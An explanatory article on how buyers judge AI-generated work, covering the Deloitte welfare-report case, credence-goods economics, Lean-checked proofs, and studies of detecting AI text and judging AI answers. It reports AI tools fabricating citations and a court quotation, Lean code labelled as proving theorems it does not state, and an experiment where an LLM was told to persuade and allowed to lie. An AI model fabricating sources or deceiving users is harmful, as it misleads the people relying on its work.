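# Can buyers of AI-generated work tell when quality has dropped?

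## What a buyer of AI work can and cannot see

AI-generated work is text, images, computer code, analysis or advice produced wholly or partly by an AI system. Most written work of this kind comes from large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write, answer questions and produce code. People buy AI-generated work as a finished book or picture, as part of a job they pay a person or firm to do, or through a subscription to the model itself. The seller usually knows more than the buyer about its quality. Quality here means how well the work serves the buyer's purpose, and errors reduce it even if the buyer never sees them. Economists have studied sales like this since about 1970, using examples such as used cars, canned fish and engine repairs, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI-generated work.

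### One purchase, from delivery onwards

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which governs penalties for welfare recipients. The department wanted independent advice on whether the underlying system was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's 237-page final report was dated 4 July 2025.

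On 22 August a journalist wrote to the department with a list of complaints from a welfare academic. Across six pages, Deloitte had cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. An article by Terry Carney was real, but Deloitte had got its title wrong and, according to the complaint, used it to support a point it did not make. Newsday (2025) named the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University and reported that Deloitte had also included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

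When the report arrived, the department could see that it was long, orderly and professional in tone, and that it covered the questions in the brief. The department could also have looked up the footnotes, and a few minutes with a library catalogue would have raised doubts about the Crawford titles. But a client pays a large firm partly so that it doesn't have to check every reference in 237 pages.

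Seven weeks later, an outsider who knew the literature spotted the false references. The department had agreed to the use of AI tools to analyse computer code. It did not learn until September, from a letter Deloitte had sent to a different department, that the firm had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department demanded back the last instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte refunded it.

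We may never know whether the findings were right. Deloitte corrected the references and the court summary, and wrote on 26 September that none of this changed its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, but Deloitte was relying on its own review, conducted under its chief risk officer. To test that conclusion, the department would have to pay someone else to redo much of the work.

Fortune (2025) reported allegations of fabricated research in a second Deloitte report, this one for a Canadian province. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) describes how KPMG withdrew a study of AI agents eight months after releasing it, when a detection company found invented and mangled citations. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) covers the latest accusation, which concerns up to 15 fictitious citations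 and case studies. KPMG and Accenture published those documents themselves, so no client paid for faulty work, but the KPMG case gives some idea of how long false citations can remain public.

### Three different questions

News stories about cases like these tend to mix up three questions. The first is about provenance, meaning whether a person or an AI made the work and, if an AI, which one. The second is about quality, meaning how good the work is. The third is whether there has been a quality drop, which here means a fall in quality while the name and the price stay the same.

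Whether AI produced a piece of work and whether the work is good are separate questions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. By mid-November, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, OpenAI had retracted three of them because of a sign error. Knowing that AI produced all 722 doesn't help a reader identify the three bad ones, and sign errors are also common among human mathematicians. In the Australian case, the department would have had the same complaint about quality if a junior consultant had invented the Crawford titles. None of the errors listed in the correspondence concerned the code analysis, where the department had approved the use of AI.

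A buyer needs at least two observations to see a drop in quality. Suppose a shop pays for an LLM that answers customers' questions, and the LLM gets 96 in 100 right in March and 91 in June. The service is still good, perhaps better than the staff it replaced, but the shop is paying the same for fewer correct answers. A rival service that got 80 right all year would be worse, but its quality would not have dropped. The department had only one report, so it had no earlier version to compare it with.

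Knowing who or what produced the work still helps a buyer decide what to check. If the department had known that an LLM had filled in the citations, somebody would presumably have checked a few. But this knowledge is a poor substitute for checking, and a buyer who judges quality by whether AI made the work will reject good AI work and accept bad human work.

### Search, experience and credence

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson introduced a way to classify the qualities of products by how much a buyer can find out about them, and when. His later paper *Advertising as Information* restates the distinction between "search qualities", which a consumer can determine by inspection before buying, and "experience qualities", which the consumer learns only afterwards. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. A tuna buyer's main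 power over the seller is to refuse to buy the brand again.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot properly judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example. The car runs again, so the repair was sufficient, but the owner cannot tell whether it was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define these goods a little more narrowly, as ones where an expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. They list what can go wrong:

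- undertreatment, where the customer needs an elaborate service and gets a simple one;
- overtreatment, where a simple service would have done;
- overcharging, where the customer gets the simple service and pays for the elaborate one.

Hence the old advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced part.

Nelson wrote about *qualities*, and one product can have all three kinds. The Deloitte report's layout was a search quality, its references became an experience quality because nobody checked them in time, and the soundness of its conclusions is a credence quality. A quality's class also depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a patient with medical training may be able to judge a proposed treatment, which reduces or removes the credence problem for that patient. Similarly, Crawford could immediately recognize an invented book listed under Crawford's name.

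Some AI output is close to a pure search good. A person who wants a picture of a fox for a birthday card can tell whether it is suitable by looking at it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that chat, images and short bursts of code were the first AI products to catch on because people can verify the output in seconds. That seems right for images, but it overstates how easily people can verify chat. A reader can see in seconds that a reply is fluent and on topic, but if the reply contains a drug dose, checking the dose matters more and takes much longer.

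### A proof that anyone can check

The best case for the buyer comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's LLM. It fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Nobody is going to read all of that, but people can know that the proof is correct without reading it.

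When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes the result, a formal proof, as one that holds at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. MIT lecture notes describe everything outside the kernel, including code from LLMs, as "untrusted search". The kernel applies the same checks to a step from Claude as to a step from a professor, so whether a proof passes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

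Rubinstein compiled all the files and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein then replayed every file through the kernel and ran a second kernel, written independently by other programmers, over the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. There were no errors. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the second kernel checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

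People still have one job, which is to make sure that the computer has checked the right claim. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Stating this in Lean with its natural numbers is a mistake, because they include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless, since no proof of a false statement will compile. The danger is a statement that is true but easier to prove than its name suggests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated formula, label it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove something else. Among 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

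This was not a worry with the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Even here, quality depends on what the buyer wants. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from several LLMs. The version of 22 November runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. A mathematician who wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true had the answer within a day, but one who wanted to understand why was still waiting for a complete guide.

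### Code and advice

A client can partly check code on delivery by running it against a test suite, which is a set of inputs with known right answers. The tests show whether the program handles those inputs correctly, but not whether it handles others. A proof can cover the remaining inputs. De Moura (2026, *Lean*) reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, passed the test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. A client who gets tests but no proof will discover some bugs only when using the program, and may never learn of a security hole if no attacker exploits it.

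Medical and legal advice is largely a credence good, whoever gives it. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice to rest a sore knee and recovers does not know whether the knee would have healed anyway. A tenant who loses a dispute does not know whether better advice would have won it. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) stress that the classic problem arises when the customer lacks expertise and the same expert both diagnoses the problem and sells the cure. A chatbot's user also lacks expertise, but the owner of a chatbot sold for a flat monthly fee may not have the mechanic's motive to oversell, because the chatbot does not sell knee surgery. An AI agent that decides how much work a task needs, does the work and charges by the amount is much more like the mechanic.

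### Who is buying, and from whom

Readers and viewers of finished works pay for a copy of a book, or for an image or the right to use it. The seller is an author, artist, publisher or marketplace. These buyers can usually look at a sample first, and the price is often low enough that a bad purchase is only an annoyance. They rarely see how the work was made.

Clients and employers pay a person or firm for work done with or without AI. They are paying partly for the judgement of whoever signs it. The department was this kind of buyer, and the surprise was that the actual AI use differed from what it had approved.

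Subscribers and developers pay for the model itself. Subscribers pay an AI company a monthly fee. Developers connect their own software to the model through an API, which carries requests and answers, and pay for what they use. Usage is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a fixed price per token as the usual arrangement. Petrol is also sold at a fixed price per unit, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives it as an example of an "ordinary" good, one whose characteristics everybody knows. But a customer buying tokens cannot check the token count. *Token Inflation* (2026) explains that the customer sees the question, the final answer and the count that the provider reports. The bill may also include reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, which the provider keeps hidden. Whether quality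 has dropped matters most to these customers because they keep buying answers for months.

One organisation can be more than one kind of buyer. The Australian department held the licence for the LLM tools it had approved for the code analysis, and hosted them on its own systems. It was therefore buying both a model and a report, and what it could not see was different in each role.

### Three terms from economics

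Information asymmetry means that one side of a sale, usually the seller, knows more about quality than the other. Deloitte, unlike the department, was in a position to know where its citations came from.

When buyers cannot tell good work from bad, they will pay only for average quality. That price does not cover the cost of good work, so good sellers leave the market. This is adverse selection. George Akerlof made the argument in 1970 with used cars, where bad ones are called "lemons".

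Moral hazard occurs when a seller cuts effort or quality because the buyer cannot observe it. An AI provider would be doing this if it quietly gave weaker answers at the same price and kept the savings.

A buyer who gets bad work often cannot tell whether the seller was never any good or was good but cut corners on this job.

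## Whether people can recognise AI-written work

To test whether people can recognise AI-written work, researchers usually give readers a shuffled mix of texts by people and by an LLM on the same subjects, and ask them to label each one "human" or "AI". When half the texts are human, a reader who guesses at random will get about half the labels right, as will one who calls everything human, so 50% counts as chance. The benchmark changes when the mix is uneven, because if an LLM wrote 90 of 100 texts, a reader can score 90% by answering "AI" every time.

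Even in a balanced test, with equal numbers of AI and human texts, a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake a reader makes. Suppose two readers each get 75 of 100 texts right. One catches all 50 AI texts but also labels 25 human texts as AI. The other labels every human text correctly but misses 25 AI texts. The difference matters a great deal to an editor who has to write to the accused authors. Careful researchers therefore report both the share of AI texts that readers catch (the true positive rate) and the share of human texts that they wrongly call AI (the false positive rate).

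*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that participants correctly identified 67.3% of the human-written posts and 43.0% of the posts that an LLM had altered. Participants leaned towards answering "human", which helped them with the human posts and hurt them with the others, so their pooled accuracy of 49% doesn't show that they were guessing at random. It was also well below the 75% they would have scored by answering "AI" every time, because three-quarters of the judgements concerned AI-altered posts.

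### Ordinary readers

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) is the broadest summary of recent experiments. This systematic review covers 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026, selected from the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results. The studies tested restaurant reviews, student essays, medical-school applications and radiology reports, as well as images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers were not confident that people could recognise AI-generated work better than chance, while in six they concluded that people could.

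Text was the hardest to recognise. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and all three for voices. One of the two came from Hungarian readers of short narratives, who were right 66% of the time. The other came from a study of 21 people who had conversations with an on-screen character. Participants who were told beforehand, in one sentence, that they might be talking to a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't. That effect is large, but the study is small and needs repeating.

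Ramos calculated the margins of error behind the "two of 24" from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each judge read. Two raters of applications to a physical-therapy course were 97% and 99% accurate at spotting AI statements, and two poetry critics both picked out the AI poem. Neither result counts as clearly above chance, because with only two judges even a perfect score could be luck. This rule is sensible if the question is about people in general, but it means the tally will hardly ever reflect the ability of a handful of excellent judges.

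In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, who used sliders to rate how human a piece of news seemed and, separately, how genuine. The machine-written pieces came from six LLMs, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o. Participants' ratings of how human the text seemed did not differ significantly between human and machine text, and all six models averaged between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 (certainly machine) to 1 (certainly human). Participants improved over their first 15 to 20 pieces. After about 30 they got worse and increasingly answered "fake", which Loth and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

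The data look too thin to support the paper's conclusion that people cannot tell. About 98% of the pieces were machine-written, so probably fewer than 50 of the judgements were of human-written work. The totals are also odd, because according to the paper every participant judged at least five pieces, and 1,054 participants would then have produced more than 5,000 judgements. The learning effect has some support elsewhere. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils worked in a live group with LLM agents that imitated other players' writing, and the pupils got better at picking out the impostors with repeated exposure.

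### People who write with LLMs

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for good judges rather than average ones. They took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications and had LLMs write a counterpart to each, using the same title and subtitle. They split the 300 articles into five balanced batches of 60. They paid readers $2 per article and gave them no feedback on their answers.

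In a study by Russell and colleagues, five people judged whether each article in a first batch was written by a human or by AI. Four of them never used LLMs for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth edited LLM text every day and was almost perfect. Four more people who often used LLMs for writing then judged the same batch and did about as well. On that batch, the five frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled 3% or 4% of the human ones. Across all five batches, their majority vote was right on 299 of the 300 articles.

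If an editor received 100 submissions, ten of them written by an LLM, readers like the four non-users would flag about six of the ten, along with 47 of the 90 written by people. The frequent users would flag nine of the ten, along with three or four written by people.

An average over ordinary readers hides people like this. If five in 100 readers were as good as the frequent users and the rest were as bad as the non-users, the average accuracy would be about 55%. A researcher would report that people can barely tell, which would be true on average but not of those five readers.

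The non-users relied on poor signs of AI, such as fancy words and a neutral tone, and wrongly believed that people write more grammatically than machines. The frequent users knew that LLMs make fewer grammatical mistakes than people do. They looked for particular words that LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and 53.1% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary. They also noticed repeated sentence patterns, examples that always came in threes, and quotations in which every expert sounded like the article itself. One of them noticed how often certain names appeared, and 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones contained an Emily or a Sarah. People learn habits like this by reading a lot of LLM output, not from a general idea of how a machine writes.

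The five readers were less reliable individually than as a majority vote. One mistook 30% of the human-written articles for AI in the batch that included Claude's articles. Another treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, which stopped working when OpenAI's o1-pro began to use them. This reader caught 16.7% of the o1-pro articles in one batch and none in the next, where the researchers had told o1-pro which clues to avoid. The other four readers outvoted this one. At $10 an article, hiring five such readers is affordable for a disputed prize but far too expensive for a marketplace. All the AI articles also came from 2024 models, so the same five people might not get 299 out of 300 right today.

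Some buyers already rely on this kind of judgement, such as researchers who pay strangers to answer surveys and do not want answers from an LLM. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters suspected that 17.9% of the responses came from an LLM, and other checks also flagged 80% of the participants the raters suspected. The paper's explanation is that respondents are not yet trying to hide their LLM use, but buyers cannot count on that continuing.

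### Asking a model

In May 2026, a contender for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI to write their story. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The writer was later cleared of misconduct and won the overall prize.

A year or two earlier, the mockery would have been fair. When Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label their articles, it identified all the ordinary GPT-4o articles but only 6.7% of the disguised o1-pro ones. Models have improved quickly since then. In *Frontier models need only one text*, a preprint from December 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave 72 models the same instructions and one text at a time, with no web access and no examples. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) was 55% accurate about who wrote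 the prose, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026).

They also ran ten models on a much larger collection of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing, and scored them on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts written entirely by AI, as did Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained only for this task. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none.

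Bradley Emi, one of the paper's authors, works for Pangram Labs. The main result does little to promote Pangram, though, since it means that customers can get much the same service from a general-purpose model. The paper estimates that checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Emi's connection matters more in a follow-up test on 1,000 news articles published after the models' release, because the test treated Pangram's labels as correct. Of the articles that Pangram labelled human, the leading models labelled between 0.5% and 5% as AI. Some of those articles may have been AI work that Pangram missed.

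The models did worse when a person had supplied the ideas and an LLM had written or polished the words. Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as AI in 81.2% of these documents, and the other leading closed models did so in 77% to 81%. Some of the misses are debatable, because the datasets count any text that an LLM has edited as AI, and the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. The models correctly identified the ideas as human at least 95% of the time, which may be more useful to somebody buying a consultant's report. When a person had rewritten an LLM's ideas in their own words, Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI in 98% of cases, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%.

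A buyer therefore no longer needs to be a frequent LLM user, or hire five of them, to identify AI writing. Anyone with a subscription to a leading model can paste in a chapter and get a verdict, with reasons and quotations, that is right far more often than an ordinary reader's. Accuracy still depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download and run, misclassified 14% of the fully human documents as AI-written.

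The type of text matters too. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), an LLM scored answers from real students and from LLMs on how likely they were to be AI-written. On a reflection exercise, it correctly scored the LLM answers higher. On a short-answer question, it scored the students' answers higher, at an average of 74.1 out of 100 compared with 68.6 for the LLM answers. LLM answers with deliberate typos scored only 51.7. A buyer checking a two-line product review can't count on the accuracy that Desai and colleagues found on documents averaging 751 words.

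Models can also often identify which company's AI wrote a text. Fable 5.2 identified the right developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but it identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. A customer who suspects that a provider has switched to a cheaper version will need another way to check.

### Accusations in Amazon reviews

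People in experiments know that some of the texts come from AI, but shoppers usually aren't told this. To see what shoppers say unprompted, Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. An LLM identified 38 of the reviews as alleging AI authorship. These made up 35.1% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI and 5.7% of those of gardening books, the next highest category.

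The 35.1% represents only 13 of 37 reviews, and all 13 are about the same three books. The 37 were the critical reviews that other shoppers had voted most helpful, so the figure is weak evidence of how many readers were suspicious.

Some reviewers had real evidence. One wrote that a herb guide's author did not exist and that the book had photos of the wrong plants. Another noticed leaves growing out of a character's head in a colouring book. But only seven of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify rested mainly on visible AI output or an untraceable author. Another seven offered no evidence, and most of the rest pointed to the style, shallow content or poor writing.

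Reviewers often used "AI-generated" just as an insult. Two applied it to books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A book's subject also seems to prompt the suspicion. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about history, self-help or gardening. Some reviewers cited bad grammar as proof of AI, an assumption that did not work for the non-users in Russell's study. However, an old or cheap model could have written some of these books badly.

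Dibia suggests giving weight to an accusation when several reviewers make it independently and at least some cite concrete evidence. This standard seems sensible. It is also strict, since only four of the eight books that drew two or more accusations meet it.

Shoppers who look only at star ratings will miss these complaints. The most-flagged book, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, had an average of 4.1 stars and 4,603 reviews, yet nine of the 18 critical reviews in the sample alleged AI authorship. Dibia takes no position on whether the reviewers were right about any of the books, and a detector might not have settled it. Dibia cites *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which found that leading detectors flagged 97% of literary prose from ordinary prompts, but only 3% of the prose from a model with extra training on one author's works.

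### From provenance to quality

Most of the reviewers' complaints were about problems such as thin content and wrong photos, and finding out who or what wrote the books would not settle them. All six accusations in the computer-security category were about guides to certification exams. Such guides are formulaic because they follow the published exam objectives, and a candidate who passes has little reason to care who wrote the guide.

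Readers who don't separate a text's origin from its quality also misjudge its origin. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised the origin of AI-written text 58.6% of the time when its content was fake, but only 44.6% of the time when it was true. They seem to have taken apparent falsehood as a sign of AI, so they more often mistook accurate AI writing for human work. If buyers do the same, they will remember the bad AI work they recognised but credit good AI work to people, and so will underrate AI work and overrate human work.

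Good prose was never very strong evidence. Ramos points out that applicants with money could pay for a polished personal statement long before LLMs existed, and argues that readers should look for verifiable facts about what the applicant has done. Similarly, a gardener might well be able to use a leading model to find out whether an LLM wrote the herb guide's text, but would still have to ask someone who knows herbs which photos show the wrong plants.

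## Whether people can judge how good AI work is

Buyers who can't check a piece of work judge it by cues they can see, such as how well it reads, how long it is, how sure it sounds, whether it has references and who is selling it. A cue like this helps only if good work has more of it than bad work. A long report used to be some evidence that a person had spent time on the problem, but an LLM can produce ten pages almost as easily as one.

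### Length, confidence and fluency

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people an LLM's answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. To test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the study compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counted how often a participant had given the right one the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%. Participants who read the LLMs' normal explanations scored 59% or 60%. The LLMs' own probabilities for their answers, which users don't normally see, scored 75% to 78%.

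The researchers then varied the explanations. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But length did not indicate whether an answer was correct, and people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (54%) than with none (57%).

Confident wording also raised trust, but it can be made to help people judge answers. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the LLM's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a re-analysis of existing data, and no product that works this way was tested. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, presumably because people can know an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

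Those LLMs dated from 2024 or earlier. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used text from GPT-5 and recruited 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare. Each judged 15 answers to reasoning questions, and seven of the answers contained a planted error. The professionals had an estimated 25% chance of catching a wrong answer when the text was short, 54% when it was medium-length and 31% when it was long.

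The advantage of medium length is uncertain, because the seven wrong answers were split across three lengths, with only two or three at each, and one easy question could explain the difference. The low overall detection rate is more worrying. Professionals paid $70 an hour missed the errors more than half the time, even though the researchers had planted them in the final conclusion and left the reasoning above it intact, so a reader only had to notice that the two didn't match.

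Errors seem harder to spot in fluent writing. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbot answers became more fluent and plausible. An AI's explanations can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

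### References

References are a better cue, at least for readers who open them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system that looks up and cites textbooks, guidelines and case reports. The physicians judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

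Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The citations did help indicate whether an answer was correct, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who judged a question found at least one supporting source, compared with 65.8% when they didn't.

The same cue made CORA's mistakes harder to resist. When physicians had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more likely to call a source supportive. Overall, CORA still helped far more often than it harmed, leading physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

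Readers learn much less from seeing that a report has references. The citations for invented books in Deloitte's report for the Australian government included a publisher, a year and page numbers. According to the complaint in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations correspondence, the books were also plausible because Lisa Burton Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law.

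A letter released by the Department of Finance gives Deloitte's explanation. Staff had put the complete source list and their draft citations into AI tools and told the tools to complete the citations according to a style guide. According to the letter, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. On 14 October 2025 Deloitte (2025) apologised and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, Deloitte, which sells auditing and assurance, missed the false references.

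Chris Rudge, the academic who caught the fabrications, found more than a dozen attributed to colleagues, according to Accounting Times. The *Australian Financial Review* broke the story in August 2025. Deloitte refunded about 22% of the original contract price. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations told readers of the replacement report that it contained "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte had also corrected its summary of a court case.

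Deloitte's name presumably discouraged checking too, even though the work was unsound. Experiments on the effect of a source's name mostly use generic labels such as "doctor" or "AI", so they can't show whether a famous firm's name predicts sound work.

### Advice that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who take advice repeatedly learn how good the adviser is. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got only about half of them right alone. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an LLM. In the first four conversations, the LLM always argued for the right answer with one group and always for the wrong answer with another. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

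In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. By the fifth question, the LLM that had always been right persuaded 95% of its group, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, students did not learn the correct answers, and the LLM that had given four wrong answers in a row persuaded 89% of its group, compared with 90% for the one that had always been right.

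Students felt unsure about the fifth question in those experiments, so a third experiment with 420 students tested whether the LLM could talk them out of a correct answer that they held with 95% confidence on average. With feedback, the previously reliable LLM succeeded 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the reliable one succeeded 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

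Jones and colleagues told the LLM to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people. The effect of feedback is the more useful result. Even without feedback, the students later rated the always-wrong LLM as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), so they had noticed some difference but hadn't acted on it.

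Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, found much the same with an algorithm that helped 1,263 people with an estimation task. Participants could not verify the algorithm's quality even after using it. Explaining how it worked helped them recognise its bias, but they made worse decisions. Telling them the right answer after every round led to better decisions, but buyers of advice often don't learn the right answer, or learn it only years later.

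### Lay readers and experts

An expert can supply some of the missing feedback. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. Lay participants then read a selection of the AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source of each. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

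The "low accuracy" category was broad, though. One "yes" and three "maybes" from the physicians were enough to put an answer in it, so some of these answers may have been more vague than wrong. At least some of the doctors' answers also looked hastily typed, with spelling mistakes and missing words, and participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. Participants may have rated the AI answers as more valid partly because they were written more clearly.

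Lay readers also do badly when they overrule an LLM. In the exam-question experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants agreed with the LLM 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those questions.

Expertise helps people judge work only in their own field, and even there it helps only partly. The professionals in Friedman's study were used to analytical work but still missed conclusions that contradicted the argument. The dermatology physicians got almost three in ten questions wrong before they saw CORA's answers.

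### Comparing two versions

Even an expert learns little about an LLM from one answer. Suppose a firm's old LLM gets 90% of tax questions right and its replacement gets 85%. An accountant who sees one wrong answer from the new LLM can't conclude that it is worse, because the old one was also wrong one time in ten.

Suppose the accountants grade both LLMs' answers to the same 200 questions without knowing which LLM wrote which. Both are right on 165 questions and both are wrong on 15, so those 180 questions don't show which LLM is better. On the remaining 20, the old LLM is right 15 times and the new one five times. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

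Grading two LLMs on the same 200 questions is more informative than giving each a different set, because neither can score higher by getting easier questions. With different sets, two equally good LLMs would show a gap at least as large as the one between 90% and 85% about 13% of the time, partly because one might get easier questions. An ordinary buyer sees one version's answers to whatever questions came up that week, and usually has no grades for them.

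Seeing answers side by side isn't enough if the reader can't assess them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) showed raters unnamed answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 real medical questions, side by side and in random order. Five physicians rated the three models differently, while ten lay people rated them almost the same. But the physicians rated qualities such as medical accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated how clear, usable and trustworthy the answers were. With so few raters, the result is suggestive at best.

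Graders also need to be unaware of who or what produced the work. Shekar and colleagues had six physicians grade answers from AI and from doctors without knowing which was which, and the marks for accuracy, strength and completeness didn't differ significantly between the two. Three other physicians, who knew the source, marked the AI answers lower on all three. Knowing the source may not explain the whole gap, because these were different graders and they had already graded the AI answers once.

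### The label "made by AI"

Readers in other experiments reacted like the physicians who knew the source. Berg, Raj and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. In a typical one, everybody read creative writing by ChatGPT, but some were told that a person had written it. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average when participants believed that AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. However, the study's *Online Appendix* describes one experiment with 2,755 participants in which the AI label reduced enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of creativity or quality.

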